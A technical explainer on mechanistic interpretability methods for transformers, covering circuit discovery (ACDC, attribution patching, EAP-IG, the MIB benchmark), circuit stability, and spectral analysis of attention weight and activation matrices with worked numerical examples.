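ACDC's best-known result is for the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five component types in the manual circuit. But Conmy and colleagues used a version of the manual circuit with 262 edges, so ACDC recovered about a quarter of it.

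The greater-than result also depended on the settings. The run used τ = 0.01585 and replaced KL divergence with the difference in probability between right and wrong years. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC separated the manual circuit's edges from the rest across a range of thresholds. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for random guessing. The AUC was 0.853 with KL divergence but 0.461 with the probability difference. They interpolated pessimistically between thresholds, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that ACDC did worse than chance. It does suggest that someone without a manual circuit to compare against could easily have picked a poor threshold.

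ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. Conmy and colleagues don't give a time for the greater-than run, but an IOI run with 50 prompts took 8 minutes on an A100 GPU. That run used a simplified graph that didn't separate each head's queries, keys and values. Larger runs that kept over 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours.

The 8-minute run found nine heads, all in the 26-head IOI circuit, but missed the negative name movers. Runs that used the logit difference didn't find them at any threshold. With KL divergence and a very low threshold, ACDC found them, along with several heads that Wang and colleagues had not included.

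OR structures are another problem, because ACDC tests each edge after removing earlier ones. It drops the first of two interchangeable edges and then keeps the second, so the search order determines which one the circuit contains. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC's circuits for the IOI task varied substantially when only the order of the heads within each layer changed.

### Attribution patching

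Nanda proposed attribution patching as a fast approximation that estimates every patch at once. Let m(a) be the metric in the corrupted run when a particular activation has the value a. Denoising this activation changes the metric by exactly m(a clean) − m(a corrupted). If m is close to a straight line between these two values, its slope at the corrupted value is enough to estimate the change:

estimated effect = (a clean − a corrupted) · gradient of m at a corrupted

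Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (1, 0) in the corrupted run and (3, 1) in the clean run, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.8. Two forward passes give the clean and corrupted values of every activation, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four. In GPT-2 XL, patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, so attribution patching is roughly 30,000 times faster.

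Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each edge by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient of the metric with respect to the receiver's input, then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. Syed and colleagues worked in the noising direction, so they took the gradient in the clean run. KL divergence can't be the metric in this setup because it is at its minimum in the unpatched clean run, so all its gradients are zero.

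EAP matched the manual circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, even though its estimates were inaccurate. On a Python documentation task in a four-layer model, estimated and exact effects correlated weakly (R² = 0.27), and EAP overestimated effects by about a factor of two. EAP seems to have ranked edges well enough despite these errors. The manual circuits are also imperfect, so agreement with them is only rough evidence. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which improved the results on the Python task.

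### Where the approximation fails

Attribution patching can miss important components when attention is saturated, meaning that a head gives nearly all its attention to one token. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and one scores 7 points higher than the other. The softmax gives that token a weight of 0.999, where the slope is only 0.0009. If a patch lowers the gap by 14 points, from 7 to −7, the weight falls to 0.001. Attribution patching's linear estimate of the change is −14 × 0.0009 = −0.013, but the true change is −0.998.

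*AtP* (2024), a paper on scaling up attribution patching, deals with this by recomputing the softmax exactly when patching queries or keys and using gradients only for the computation after it. The paper also finds that components can be missed when positive and negative effects nearly cancel, so it randomly drops parts of the backward pass to keep the same effects from cancelling every time.

The approximation also works better for small changes than for large ones. Nanda reports that it is decent for the outputs of single heads but poor for the whole residual stream. Errors should be largest when a patch makes a large change in an early layer, because the altered activation passes through many more nonlinear steps before it reaches the logits. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which would account for some of this nonlinearity.

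Another remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean values. In the softmax example, the slope is small at both ends but reaches 0.25 in the middle, where the two tokens have equal scores. Averaging the slope over six evenly spaced points gives 0.058, and the estimated change becomes −14 × 0.058 = −0.81, much closer to the true −0.998.

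Integrated gradients would give the exact patching effect if it used enough steps and changed only one activation. Doing this separately for every activation would lose the gain in speed, so researchers use two faster versions. EAP-IG-activations interpolates the activations one layer at a time, while EAP-IG-inputs interpolates only the token embeddings and lets the model compute the rest. With five steps in a 12-layer model, the first takes about 60 passes and the second about 5. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced EAP-IG-inputs, found that its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than EAP circuits on many tasks. Circuits from exact activation patching were sometimes better than both.

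Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, which are then tested by exact patching of the highest-scoring components. False positives matter little because exact patching removes them. False negatives are more serious because a component with a low score may never get an exact test. *AtP* suggests checking for them by patching random subsets of the low-scoring components.

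### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria. In the formulas below, F is the average logit difference, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and C∖K is the circuit without a set of heads K.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so the circuit alone should perform about as well as the model.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K within the circuit, so removing the same heads should affect the circuit and the model equally.
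- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which removing v as well as K changes F(C∖K) substantially.

A circuit can be faithful even if it leaves out substitute components. If a model contains two identical sub-circuits and needs only one, either one is perfectly faithful on its own. But a proposed circuit with only one of them fails the completeness test, because removing that sub-circuit leaves the proposed circuit with nothing, while the full model still does the task using the other. The minimality test allows other heads to be removed first because neither sub-circuit seems necessary while the other is present.

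The IOI results show that a circuit can be faithful without being complete. A simplified circuit with 13 of the 26 heads, and no backup or negative name movers, differed from the model by only 0.1 in logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes showed that the simplified circuit was incomplete, while the full circuit passed these tests. Every head in the full circuit also passed the minimality test, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, which is too many to test completeness exhaustively.

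Comparing the circuit with random circuits of equal size also shows whether the search found anything about the task, or whether keeping that many edges at random would have restored the behaviour.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark to compare methods for finding circuits on the same terms. It covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and ARC, a set of school science questions with an Easy and a Challenge part. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. For each circuit, Mueller and colleagues replace all other edges with activations from a corrupted prompt and compute

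faithfulness = (LD circuit − LD empty circuit) / (LD model − LD empty circuit)

They do this at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and plot faithfulness against size. The area under the curve is the circuit performance ratio (CPR). Higher is better, so CPR rewards finding components that help with the task. The area between the curve and 1 is the circuit-model distance (CMD). The best score is 0, so CMD rewards matching the model, including the components that harm its performance.

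Because the true circuits in these models are unknown, Mueller and colleagues added InterpBench, a small transformer trained to implement a known IOI circuit. For this model they report an AUC for separating the edges in the circuit from the rest. The table gives some of their results, for which they replaced the activations on removed edges with corrupted ones. All columns after the first are CMD scores.

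| Method | InterpBench, AUC (higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Llama | Colours, Qwen | ARC Challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.36 | not run |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
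| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

EAP-IG-inputs did best on average across both metrics. The clearest gain over plain EAP was on IOI in Qwen, where CMD fell from 0.15 to 0.02 and CPR rose from 0.26 (slightly below random circuits) to 1.63. A CPR above 1 means the circuits have a larger logit difference than the full model, because they leave out components that lower it.

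Exact edge patching did worse than its approximations in several cases. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they could run it on only a few examples. Like attribution patching, exact patching also tests edges one at a time, so it can't predict the effect of removing thousands at once.

CMD barely reflects how faithful small circuits are, because it weights every percentage point of edges equally. Half of the weight goes to circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges, while circuits below 1% contribute at most about 0.01 to the score if their faithfulness lies between 0 and 1. ACDC's greater-than circuit contains about 0.2% of the edges, so a method could fail completely at that size and still have an excellent CMD score.

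The ranking may also differ for other models and metrics. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared EAP-IG with ACDC, which is not among MIB's baselines, on Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters. At matched circuit sizes, EAP-IG recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy and ACDC recovered 79–99%. Accuracy is a stricter measure than the logit difference, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

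### How stable the circuits are

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on MIB, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well. This suggests that some of what a single search finds is noise.

Several studies measured this noise by repeating a search and calculating the share of edges that the resulting circuits had in common. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports average overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across three random seeds for twelve combinations of model and task. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, the overlap was 0.8 to 1.0 when both the seed and the subset of prompts changed. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that stability in vision transformers rose steadily as the number of images per search increased from 8 to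 128. *Certified Circuits* (2026) combined 1,000 random deletion masks in each run on image classes and achieved an average overlap of 0.973 across 40 seeds. The noise from random sampling therefore seems manageable, at least with enough data and repeated runs.

The choice of method also affects how stable a circuit is. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces a variant called CEAP, whose circuits change less than those of EAP-IG when prompts are resampled from the same distribution. The two methods' circuits are about equally faithful, so CEAP's stability doesn't come from selecting irrelevant edges. Circuits also change with the wording of the prompts, so the study analyses each sentence template separately. More data from a single template wouldn't reveal this difference.

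*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied many of the analyst's choices together, including the ablation method, corrupted prompts, metric, circuit size and sample of prompts. All the options came from published implementations. The resulting circuits had an average instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. They were more consistent than chance, but still depended heavily on choices that other researchers could reasonably have made differently. The study covers only one model and one task, so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

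Even a stable circuit can score very differently depending on the test. The twelve circuits in *CircuitKIT* all scored at least 0.91 under patching. When everything outside the circuit was set to zero, the scores ranged from 0.24 for Gemma-2 2B on IOI to 1.00 for Phi-2 on the same task. *CircuitKIT* also compared IOI circuits from different search methods. EAP and its variants recovered the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, while CD-T found an equally faithful circuit containing none of them. Faithfulness can't show which of these circuits the model normally relies on. Removing each one from the full model would be more informative, since the model should lose the behaviour if it has no substitute for that circuit.

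## Spectra of weight matrices

Two circuits that share no heads can both reproduce a behaviour under patching, so it helps to know what each head's weights allow it to do.

### Computing and reading the plot

A head's QK matrix in GPT-2 small has 768 singular values, but its rank is at most 64, so at least 704 of them are zero, apart from rounding errors. The sharp drop after the 64th value comes from the width of the head and would appear in an untrained model too, so only the shape of the curve before the drop is informative. The same is true of OV matrices. MLP weight matrices have no such bottleneck, so all 768 of their singular values can be well above zero.

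There is no need to decompose the full matrix. If Q and K have the singular value decompositions Q = A₁S₁B₁ᵀ and K = A₂S₂B₂ᵀ, then

QᵀK = B₁ (S₁A₁ᵀA₂S₂) B₂ᵀ

The matrix in brackets is only 64 by 64. It has the same non-zero singular values as QᵀK because B₁ and B₂ have orthonormal columns and so preserve lengths. Using the smaller matrix saves a lot of computation in a model such as Llama 3.1 405B, where QᵀK has 16,384 rows and columns.

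Wang first folds the fixed part of layer normalisation into the weights by multiplying each reading matrix by the learned scale of each coordinate and removing the one direction that layer normalisation discards. Skipping this step can change the singular values, because the learned scales stretch some coordinates more than others. The remaining scaling factor multiplies everything a component reads at a given position by the same number, so it doesn't affect which earlier component feeds that component most strongly.

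The choice of axes can also mislead. One plot of an OV matrix in GPT-2 medium, published in 2022, used a logarithmic scale and continued past the 64th value. The drop to almost zero after that value took up most of the plot's height, so the first 64 values looked nearly equal. One reader concluded that the head was roughly a projection, passing on 64 directions with the same gain and discarding the rest. Cutting the plot off at the 64th value revealed a roughly exponential decline to about 0.6.

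A single number can summarise how steep the curve is. The participation ratio, one measure of effective rank, is

PR = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²)² / (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + … + σᵣ⁴)

The participation ratio of the squared gains is 64 if all 64 channels have the same gain and 1 if only one channel has a nonzero gain. Two channels with gains of 3 and 1 give (9 + 1)² / (81 + 1) = 1.22, because the stronger one accounts for 90% of the total squared gain.

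### Singular values and eigenvalues

Matrices with the same singular values can have very different effects, as some 2 by 2 examples show.

| Matrix | Effect on a vector | Singular values | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | Leaves it unchanged | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| [[−1, 0], [0, −1]] | Reverses it | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| [[0, −1], [1, 0]] | Rotates it by 90 degrees | 1, 1 | i, −i |
| [[0, 3], [0, 0]] | Writes three times the second coordinate into the first | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

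A head whose OV matrix is the identity copies whatever it attends to, while a head whose OV matrix is the negative identity suppresses it, yet the two matrices have identical singular value plots. A matrix that reads from one direction and writes to an orthogonal one can transmit a strong signal even though all its eigenvalues are zero. Previous token heads presumably do something similar, since they have to record that "John" came before without making it look as if "John" were the current token.

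The products AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so a researcher can get those of the 768 by 768 matrix OV from the 64 by 64 matrix VO. This shortcut fails for singular values. For example, the last matrix in the table is the column (1, 0) times the row (0, 3). Multiplying them in the reverse order gives the number 0, which matches the matrix's eigenvalues but not its singular value of 3.

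### Testing whether a head copies

Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to test whether heads copy tokens. They included the embedding matrix W_E and the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives what they call the full OV circuit:

W_U · OV · W_E

Each column of this matrix lists how attending to one source token changes the logit of every possible next token. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, but its non-zero eigenvalues are the same as those of the 64 by 64 matrix V·W_E·W_U·O.

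An eigenvector of the full OV circuit is a weighted combination of tokens. If its eigenvalue is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. The tokens might be plural words, for example, or different capitalisations of one word. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries, so they describe two groups, such as singular and plural words, where each raises its own members and lowers the other's. The copying score combines all the eigenvalues:

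copying score = (sum of λᵢ) / (sum of |λᵢ|)

The score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. Eigenvalues of 4, 2 and −1 give (4 + 2 − 1)/(4 + 2 + 1) = 5/7 ≈ 0.71. A random matrix should score about 0.

In a one-layer model without MLPs, 10 of the 12 heads copied to a significant degree. Inspecting the largest entries of their matrices led to the same conclusion. Elhage and colleagues also checked the diagonal of the full OV circuit, which shows how much each token raises its own logit, and found mostly positive entries. This check isn't independent of the copying score, because a matrix's diagonal entries add up to the sum of its eigenvalues.

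The same score can test whether a QK matrix matches like with like. Induction heads have to both match and copy, and in a two-layer model all of them scored very high on both tests. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads for their strong connection to the previous token head, so they considered whether the result was circular. The positive eigenvalues are still additional evidence, because a strong connection could just as well have had negative ones.

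A head can have a high copying score without copying every token. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, the matrix [[4, −3], [2, −1]] has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so its copying score is 1. Yet attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 1. This can happen because the eigenvectors aren't at right angles to each other. Elhage and colleagues say that positive eigenvalues show that a matrix copies on average.

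"Copying" is also a loose term, since some heads in slightly larger models pass on a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronoun or verb form. Other heads attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues suggest that these heads may delete information from the residual stream to make room for more.

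### Reading singular directions as tokens

Singular values measure the strength of each channel but not its content. To find what a channel carries, a researcher can compare its singular direction with the unembedding vector of every token and list the tokens with the highest scores. In 2022, researchers applied this method to the OV matrices and MLP weights of several GPT-2 models. In head 22.10 of GPT-2 medium, the top tokens for one direction were about writing, those for others were about recordings or newspapers, and those for another were about social media. Random matrices did not produce such clusters of related words.

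The first singular direction of a head was usually uninformative, giving only very common words. Reversing both the input and the output direction leaves the channel unchanged, so the sign of a direction is arbitrary and the researchers read both ends. In head 22.3, one direction had words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other.

For the MLP layers of GPT-2 medium, the researchers labelled 960 directions by hand, counting a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens shared a theme. In the later layers, about 70–80% of the leading directions were interpretable. GPT-3 gave similar proportions when it labelled the first 30 directions of each layer. The hand labels showed interpretability declining among the weaker directions, but GPT-3's labels showed no decline over the first 30. GPT-3 also tended to assign themes to meaningless lists, and a second prompt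 that checked its answers only partly corrected this. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but the contrast with random matrices suggests that many of the clusters are real.

Subtracting a channel from the weights gives some causal evidence. On a suitable prompt, subtracting the "fire" channel from head 22.3 lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than subtracting other channels did. Subtracting the "ice" channel raised it. But subtracting one channel rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

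The method worked much less well for QK matrices and early layers. In early layers, this may be because later layers transform a direction before it reaches the unembedding, so comparing the direction directly with output tokens doesn't show what it does.

A more basic objection is that singular directions are unstable when their singular values are nearly equal. If two channels have exactly the same gain, their directions can be rotated together within the plane they span and the decomposition is still valid. If the gains are merely close, a little noise can mix the directions. For example, a matrix with 1.01 and 1.00 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the two axes as its singular directions. Adding 0.01 to each off-diagonal entry turns these directions by about 32 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 2 and 1, the same noise turns them by only 0.6 degrees. Tokens read off one of two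 nearly equal channels may therefore reflect an arbitrary mixture of the two, and only the plane they span is stable.

No two values on the replotted OV curve were especially close, so its authors doubted that mixing explained their results. However, when 64 values decline exponentially by a factor of ten in total, neighbouring values are less than 4% apart, so whether the directions are stable depends on how noisy the weights are.

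Singular directions must be orthogonal, and a head has at most 64 input directions and 64 output directions. A model that stores thousands of features in 768 dimensions can't make them all orthogonal, so singular value decomposition can recover only some of the features, or blends of several.

### When singular directions match features

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied when a QK matrix's singular directions should match the features a head looks for. They built a toy model with known features. The model compresses 20 features into 10 dimensions and learns to reconstruct them, while an attention head learns to attend whenever the query token contains feature a and the key token contains feature b.

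After training, the QK matrix had a single large singular value, whose left and right singular directions matched features a and b respectively. These two features had also become orthogonal to all the others, probably because this reduces reconstruction errors. With 100 features, 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to detect, every pair matched singular directions, and the pairs that mattered most for attention had the largest singular values.

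Franco and colleagues also proved that, for a single pair, the trained QK matrix has rank one, with singular directions

u ∝ Σ_X⁻¹a and v ∝ Σ_Y⁻¹b

Σ_X and Σ_Y describe how the features in the query and key tokens are spread over the space. If the features are spread evenly, both matrices are multiples of the identity and the match is exact. If many features cluster around one direction, the singular directions tilt away from it. When the toy model's features were spread almost as unevenly as those in the most uneven layers of GPT-2, the average cosine was above 0.75. That is far better than chance but allows an angle of up to about 41 degrees.

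In a real model the features aren't known in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested a prediction instead. The score a head gives to a query position i and a key position j splits into one term per channel:

xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ = Σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · xⱼ)

If singular directions match features, and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should make up most of the score. Franco and colleagues subtracted the average score of the other tokens, because attention to a token depends on its score relative to theirs. In heads from the IOI circuit in Pythia-160M, the terms became sparser over training, and one to four channels were typically enough to account for the whole score. A small number was also enough for most heads in GPT-2.

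The sparsity disappeared when Franco and colleagues rotated the singular directions at random but kept the singular values, so a few large singular values don't fully explain it. The largest terms often came from channels with some of the smallest singular values, which means the tail of a spectrum can be essential to a behaviour. For example, a channel with a gain of 0.5 contributes 50 if the query and key each have a component of 10 along its directions, while a channel with a gain of 5 contributes only 5 if both components are 1.

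The count of one to four channels probably overstates the sparsity, because positive and negative terms can cancel. If three channels contribute 3, 2 and −2, the first alone accounts for the total of 3, although the other two aren't small. More importantly, Franco and colleagues didn't identify features in the real models. We would expect sparse terms if singular directions match features, but sparse terms don't show that any particular direction matches a feature.

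### Comparing a spectrum with chance

The singular values of a random matrix aren't all equal, so a declining curve isn't evidence of learning by itself. The standard baseline is the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes the squared singular values of a large matrix with independent random entries. For a 64 by 768 matrix, it puts nearly all of them between

(1 − √(64/768))² = 0.51 and (1 + √(64/768))² = 1.66

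times their average. But a QK matrix is a product of two matrices, and the unevenness of one compounds that of the other. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post still marked as work in progress, simulated such products with GPT-2's dimensions and found squared singular values above the Marchenko–Pastur limit. The theory of products of random matrices gives a range of about 0.38 to 2.04 times the average. A largest value of 1.9 would look like learned structure against the single-matrix baseline, but it is normal for a product. The participation ratio of a random product is about 55, not 64.

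The post found that most heads in GPT-2 have participation ratios near the random baseline. Some, mainly in the early layers, have a few singular values far above the rest. Heads in larger models tend to have lower participation ratios relative to their width, so they rely on proportionally fewer channels. The post also reports a typical ratio of about 4 between a GPT-2 head's largest and smallest squared singular values. The range above gives about 5.4 for random products, so a ratio of 4 is not evidence of concentration.

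These results need independent confirmation. The post's text and a figure caption contradict each other about which of two example heads follows the baseline, and the post places a change in trend near layer 18 of a model that has 12 layers. A random-looking spectrum shows only that a head's gains are spread about as evenly as they would be by chance. The post is wrong to interpret it as a sign that training has not singled out any direction, because Franco and colleagues' rotated matrices have exactly the same spectra as the trained ones but not the same sparse attention.

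Some spectra have a long tail of large values that resembles a power law, in which the density of squared singular values λ is proportional to λ^(−α). A power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Martin and Mahoney proposed in 2021 that the shape of this tail shows how far a layer's training has progressed, with spectra that look random at first, then gain a few outliers, and finally develop heavy tails. For an attention head, though, there are at most 64 values to fit, and the tail may contain only ten or so, which makes it hard to distinguish a power law from other skewed distributions.

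### A proposed taxonomy of QK spectra

If spectra differ systematically between heads, researchers might use them to sort heads into types before any patching. One proposed taxonomy does this for QK matrices in the Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3 families, including Llama 3.1 405B. The procedure squares each head's singular values, divides them by their average and puts them in a 24-bin histogram. A clustering algorithm then groups heads with similar histograms into six classes.

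The average histogram of each class closely follows a gamma distribution, a family of skewed curves with a shape parameter α and a scale parameter θ. The author knows of no theoretical reason for this. The fit is also less informative than it may seem. Dividing by the average sets the mean, αθ, to 1, so each class is effectively described by one number instead of two. A good fit to a class average also doesn't show that individual heads follow the curve. The author chose six clusters to make the plots clear rather than to match structure in the data.

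The classes might save time in a circuit search such as ACDC, which could skip heads that resemble ones it has already ruled out. The author didn't test the classes against patching or any other measure of what heads do, so there is no evidence yet that heads in one class have similar functions. They may not, because reversing the sign of a QK matrix makes a head avoid the tokens it used to attend to but leaves every singular value unchanged. The QK spectrum also contains no information about the OV matrix, so it can't separate a head that copies a token from one that suppresses it.

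### The composition score

Spectra of single matrices don't show which heads work together. For this, researchers use the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the matrix through which an earlier head writes to the residual stream, and R is the matrix through which a later head reads from it. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The earlier head can affect the later one in three ways:

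| Type | R, from the later head | W, from the earlier head | What the earlier head affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-composition | QᵀK | OV | Keys |
| Q-composition | (QᵀK)ᵀ | OV | Queries |
| V-composition | OV | OV | The information copied |

The K-composition score uses the whole QK matrix, not just K, because a key direction that no query matches has no effect on attention. Such a direction has a gain near zero in QᵀK, so it contributes almost nothing to the score.

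Wang shows that the squared score is a weighted average:

C² = Σₖ Σₗ pₖ qₗ cos²θₖₗ

Here pₖ is the k-th input direction's share of the reader's total squared singular values, qₗ is the l-th output direction's share of the writer's total, and θₖₗ is the angle between the two directions. Suppose the reader has singular values of 3 and 1, so its shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the writer has a single output direction. If the writer's direction matches the reader's stronger direction, C² is 0.9 and C is 0.95. If it matches the weaker one, C² is 0.1 and C is 0.32.

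If the writer's directions are rotated at random, each squared cosine averages 1/d in a residual stream with d dimensions. The weights add up to 1, so C² also averages exactly 1/d, whatever the singular values. In GPT-2 small this is 1/768 = 0.0013, or a C of about 0.036. The variance, unlike the mean, depends on the two spectra:

Var(C²) = 2 / ((d − 1)(d + 2)) · (1/PR_R − 1/d) · (1/PR_W − 1/d)

PR_R and PR_W are the participation ratios of the reader and the writer. Two heads that each rely on a few strong channels can thus have a fairly high score by chance, while scores for heads with flatter spectra stay close to 1/d.

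Scores between whole heads are usually low, because C reaches 1 only if both matrices have a single channel and the two directions coincide. If two heads with 64 equal gains write and read the same 64 directions, C² is 1/64, so C is only 0.125. Small differences from chance can still be statistically clear. In Wang's example, the score for head 4.7 writing to the S-inhibition head 8.10 is only about 0.043, but it lies 15.7 standard deviations above chance. In Wang's census of whole models, most pairs of heads scored far above or far below chance, so exceeding chance isn't enough to single out a pair.

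The averaging can also hide a narrow but important connection. If two heads each have 64 equal gains, share one direction exactly, and are orthogonal in all their other directions, C² is 1/64² = 0.00024, well below chance. This is one reason researchers also compute the score for individual singular components.

In their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues used the score to find the link from the previous token head to the induction heads. Because of their software error, the score measured how far an induction head's queries draw on the directions into which the earlier head moves information, which is narrower than composition. This happened to be ideal for detecting induction, but it hid that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

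A high composition score C shows that the later head can read what the earlier one writes, but not whether the two heads attend to positions that let them interact on a given prompt. The score also doesn't give the sign of the effect, because negating W leaves C unchanged.

### Interference between features

Even a strong connection in the weights may serve no purpose. A model has far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the feature directions can't all be orthogonal. When a component writes one feature, every later component that reads a partly overlapping direction receives some of it. These unintended connections are called interference weights. They may explain the strong but apparently meaningless links between "all" and tokens such as "Penh" and "Gaulle" described earlier.

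In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured such weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. To get units that are easier to interpret than neurons, they trained a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLP layer using 4,096 features. They then calculated the direct connections between all tokens, positions, features and output logits, which gave about 331 million "virtual weights".

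Each connection was measured in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing the connection changes the model's output distribution. Its helpfulness is how much removing it increases the average loss, so a harmful connection has negative helpfulness.

To complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Other parts of the model usually outweigh it, so it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN". Sorting the connections by effectiveness instead of size moves "E" up to second place.

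Some large connections are helpful. For example, the largest connections for a feature that responds to Chinese text favour Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But across the model, helpful and harmful connections occur at every size, so size alone doesn't distinguish them.

Large connections can also cancel each other out. One feature responds to line breaks in code, but its largest positive inputs come from position embeddings. Turner and colleagues found that position information also reaches the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect. The two effects sum to a nearly constant offset, so position hardly affects the feature, although someone reading only the largest weights would think it did.

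Removing the 70% of connections with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Pruning by size did much worse. The most effective connections still included some harmful ones, and close to half of a random sample were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4% of connections account for 90% of the total helpfulness. That is still about 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

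These figures come from a very small model and depend on the chosen features. A better set of features might need fewer connections. The weights alone were not enough to separate useful connections from interference, so Turner and colleagues ran the model on about 537 million tokens of text to estimate the connections' effectiveness.

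## Spectra of activation and attention matrices

Running a model on text, as Turner and colleagues did, also yields activations and attention weights, and both have spectra of their own.

### Principal components and effective rank

To compute an activation spectrum, a researcher records a component's output at N token positions and stacks the vectors into a matrix with one row per position. In GPT-2 small, the row for a head can hold either the 64 numbers that the head computes before applying its output matrix or the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. The researcher then centres the matrix by subtracting the average row from every row, and computes its singular values σₖ. This procedure is principal component analysis (PCA). Each singular direction in activation space is a principal direction, and the variance along it is

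λₖ = σₖ² / N

For example, singular values of 20, 10 and 10 over 100 positions give variances of 4, 1 and 1. The participation ratio works as it does for weights, with variances in place of squared gains:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λᵣ)² / (λ₁² + … + λᵣ²) = (4 + 1 + 1)² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2

The activations vary along three directions, but one of them accounts for two thirds of the variance, so the effective rank is only 2. There are other measures of effective rank. The three in the table, where p is each direction's share of the total variance, agree when all variances are equal but can differ widely when they are uneven.

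| Measure | Formula | Variances 4, 1, 1 | One variance of 50 and fifty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | (Σλ)² / Σλ² | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Exponential of the entropy | exp(−Σ p ln p) | 2.4 | 14.1 |
| Stable rank | Σλ / largest λ | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The entropy measure is the most sensitive to weak directions, while the stable rank depends only on the strongest direction's share of the total. Some papers call the entropy measure the "participation ratio", so it's worth checking the formula before comparing values between papers.

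The spectrum also depends on the number of positions sampled. After centring, activations from 50 positions can span at most 49 directions, however many the component uses. If a head's output varied randomly and equally along 64 directions, a sample of 64 positions would give a participation ratio of about 32, and a sample of 2,000 would give about 62.

### Centring, the first token and very large coordinates

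Without centring, the average activation can dominate the spectrum. Suppose the component with variances of 4, 1 and 1 has an average output of length 10 along its third direction. Leaving the average in adds 10² = 100 to that direction's value, so the values become 4, 1 and 101, and the participation ratio falls from 2 to 1.10. The plot now shows one dominant direction, but most of its size comes from a constant vector that the component outputs at every position.

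Centring doesn't help when a few positions are extreme. Many heads attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is (an attention sink). The residual stream at that position often contains massive activations, which are very large values in a handful of coordinates. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, puts them at 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size. Even a much smaller outlier can distort a spectrum. If one position in 1,000 has a value of 300 along the third direction, it adds about 300²/1,000 = 90 to the variance there, and the participation ratio falls to 1.11. The outlier shifts the mean by only 0.3, so subtracting the mean changes almost nothing.

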